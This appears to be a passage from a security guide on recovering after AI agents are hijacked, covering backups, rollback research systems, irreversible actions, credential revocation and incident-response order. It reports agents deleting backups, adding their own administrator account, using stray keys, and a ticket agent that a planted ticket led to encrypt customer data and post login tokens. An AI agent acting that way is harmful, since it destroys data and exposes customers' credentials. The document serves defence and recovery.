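None of these copies is safe if the agent's credentials can delete it, overwrite it or shorten the time the service keeps it. The JADEPUFFER and PocketOS agents both deleted older copies along with the live data. A safer setup uses a separate backup account that reads the database and writes to storage the agent has no key to. The owner should keep the storage key off any machine where an agent runs, since agents have found and used stray keys.

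US security agencies recommend keeping offline, encrypted backups and testing them regularly, according to Industrial Cyber's *US security agencies update ransomware, data extortion prevention best practices*. An attacker with a stolen password can't reach a disconnected disk. The owner also has to keep the backup's encryption key somewhere an attack won't destroy it.

### How much work a restore loses

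Suppose a company takes a snapshot of its customer database every hour, and an agent encrypts the email addresses at 12:50. The last clean snapshot is from 12:00, so restoring it loses 50 minutes of work. The 13:00 snapshot doesn't help because it contains the encrypted addresses. A database that also archives its log of changes can recover more of that work. PostgreSQL, for example, can start from a full backup and replay the changes up to a chosen moment, such as 12:49.

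Frequent snapshots don't help if nobody notices the damage in time. If the company keeps each snapshot for seven days and discovers the encryption on day nine, the 12:00 snapshot has been gone for two days and every remaining one contains ciphertext. Customers who can't log in will complain much sooner, but an archive of old contracts might go unopened for months. The company has to keep some copies for longer than damage could plausibly go unnoticed, for example one a day for a month and one a month for a year. Automatically checking each new copy for unexpected ciphertext would reveal the damage sooner.

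By day nine, restoring the whole database would also delete nine days of new orders. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this problem on a small scale. An agent edited one paragraph of a text file, someone else then changed another, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which takes later changes into account, removed the agent's edit and kept the later change. When both edits affected the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

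The company could do something similar by copying back only the email addresses that are still encrypted. New customers, new orders and any addresses that customers had since corrected would stay as they were.

### Undoing an agent's actions as a unit

Ordinary backups run on a schedule, so a snapshot may be taken when an agent is halfway through a task. Several research systems instead save the state between the agent's steps and can undo a group of steps together, much as a database undoes an unfinished transaction.

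*Planarian*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), does this for both the agent's own computer and a remote database:

1. Between tool calls, it freezes the agent's sandbox and saves the files and the memory of running programs, storing only what has changed since the last save.
2. The agent's database commands go through a proxy. The proxy saves the old values of the affected rows before each change, and refuses commands that it can't reverse.
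3. To roll back, the proxy undoes the database changes in reverse order, and Planarian restores the sandbox.

Restoring only one of the two could leave, for example, a report on the agent's computer describing database changes that no longer exist.

Such a proxy would have saved the customers' original addresses before TrendAI's ticket agent could encrypt them. But Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, which is rarely true of a customer database. They also tested Planarian on ordinary tasks, not against an attacker who might look for the saved values.

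Other systems cover less. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores only the sandbox. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent work on a temporary copy of its files and checks the whole task before making the changes permanent. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler prototype that copies the project folder before each risky command.

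| System | What it can restore | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype by Yan | Project files | Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69 |
| DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues | Files and running programs in a sandbox | Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of total running time; a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average |
| Planarian, by Guo and colleagues | The same, plus a remote database | Tasks took 1% to 3% longer |
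| Cordon, by Chen and colleagues | Local changes | A median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds; risky tasks took 22.7% longer when Cordon waited for approvals and received them |

The tests used different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but calculating it from the timings gives about 39%. DeltaBox and Planarian have lower overhead because they save only changes, and do much of this while the agent waits for the model's next response. At these speeds, the added running time is a weak reason not to save an agent's state.

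Deciding when to roll back is harder. Yan's prototype restores the files if a command fails and discards the saved copy if it succeeds. A command that encrypts the files as intended counts as a success, so the prototype would discard the only clean copy. *CoAgent* (2026) has a similar limit. Before making a change, its tools save what they would need to undo it, such as all the database rows they are about to delete, but the system clears these copies once the session's changes become final. With either design, users still need a backup that is kept after the task ends.

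Developers who rely on Git, the standard tool for tracking code versions, may also recover less than they expect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences from the original folder, because it doesn't cover files Git isn't tracking. Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found it in only 27 of 435 works.

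### What no copy can undo

Restoring the sender's computer doesn't remove an email from the recipient's inbox. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state, existing permission to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A sent email doesn't meet the third condition. A payment may be refundable, but usually only if someone else cooperates.

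Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone, and labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them, so the count is a rough guide at best.

Delaying an irreversible action until the rest of the task has succeeded works better than trying to compensate for it afterwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task behind each one failed or was abandoned. A system that tried to compensate afterwards let 400 through. The Atomix system let none through and still delivered all 500 legitimate emails. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, 300 of the unwanted ones went out.

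That last result matters for TrendAI's token theft, where the agent posted customers' login tokens as a comment on a support ticket. The comment is an ordinary database row that anyone with permission can delete, but deleting it achieves nothing once the attacker has read it. Holding the comment back would also have failed without a check of its contents, because the agent's task finished normally. *Parallax* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

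### Cancelling and replacing credentials

The only remedy for a copied credential is to cancel it, so that the service stops accepting it. Replacing it means issuing a new one and updating every program that used the old one. In routine maintenance, administrators usually issue the new credential first to avoid an interruption. After a theft, they should cancel the old one first and accept the interruption, because the thief can keep using the stolen credential until they do.

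Cancelling one key may not shut the thief out. An open login session can survive a change of password, and the JADEPUFFER agent had added its own administrator account, which would have kept working. Some stolen information, such as a date of birth, can't be cancelled. A stolen cryptocurrency key can't be cancelled either, so its owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns against sharing keys between agents and recommends giving each agent its own identity. The owner can then cut off one agent without stopping the others.

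Restoring data can also undo a cancellation. Suppose a website accepts any login token listed in its database. If the company restores last week's copy, tokens that it has cancelled since then will work again, so it has to cancel them a second time.

Rolling back an agent can leave an unrecorded credential in place. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent requests a new cloud credential but fails before recording it. The rollback returns the agent to the moment before the request, so it asks again and gets a second credential, while the first still exists at the cloud provider. Comparing the provider's list of active credentials with the organisation's own records would reveal the first one.

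### Short lifetimes

A credential that expires soon limits the damage from a theft nobody has noticed. If a thief copies a credential at a random point in its life, a 15-minute token has an average of 7.5 minutes left and a 90-day key has 45 days. In the 2026 Nx attack, the intruder used a stolen GitHub token undetected for a week. A 15-minute token would have expired long before that, unless the intruder could renew it.

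Shortening a token's lifetime to 15 minutes doesn't reduce the risk by the same factor, because a single command can encrypt a table well within that time. A hijacked agent may also keep receiving new tokens for as long as it runs. If the agent holds a longer-lived credential for requesting tokens, a thief can steal that instead. A separate service should therefore hold that credential and issue the tokens.

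The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing separate ones on demand for high-impact actions. For an agent that sets one ticket's priority, the job may last only seconds. The drawback is that every agent stops working if the service that issues credentials fails.

### The order of response

The ransomware checklist from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, begins with finding the affected systems and isolating them immediately. NIST's current general guidance, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, treats incident response as part of managing risk across the whole organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to prepare and test procedures for a compromised agent. When an agent has encrypted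 data or taken credentials, this order makes sense:

1. Stop the agent. Cut its connections and turn off any schedule that would restart it. If possible, pause it instead of closing it, because its memory may contain the only copy of an encryption key.
2. Cancel its credentials. Anyone who has copied them can otherwise continue from another computer. Don't delete encryption keys at this stage, since that could make more data unreadable.
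3. Preserve the evidence. Save the agent's memory and transcript, the database logs, any planted text and any key they contain. Keep the encrypted data too, in case a key turns up later.
4. Restore the data. Do this on a separate system first, check the result, and then add the legitimate work done since the copy.
5. Find out what the agent had read. Cancel every credential it could have passed on, and inform the people whose data it exposed.

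The third step depends on logs that the agent could not alter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. If the logs don't show what the agent's tools returned, it is safest to assume that the agent read everything its account could open.

The fourth step can restart the attack. A restored database may contain the malicious ticket, still marked as new, and the agent will read it again when it comes back online. Someone has to remove the ticket and narrow the agent's permissions before turning it back on.

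If the agent stole tokens but damaged no data, the search for what it read should start as soon as the evidence is safe. If it also damaged data, a second person can begin that search during the restore, because a thief may already be using the tokens.
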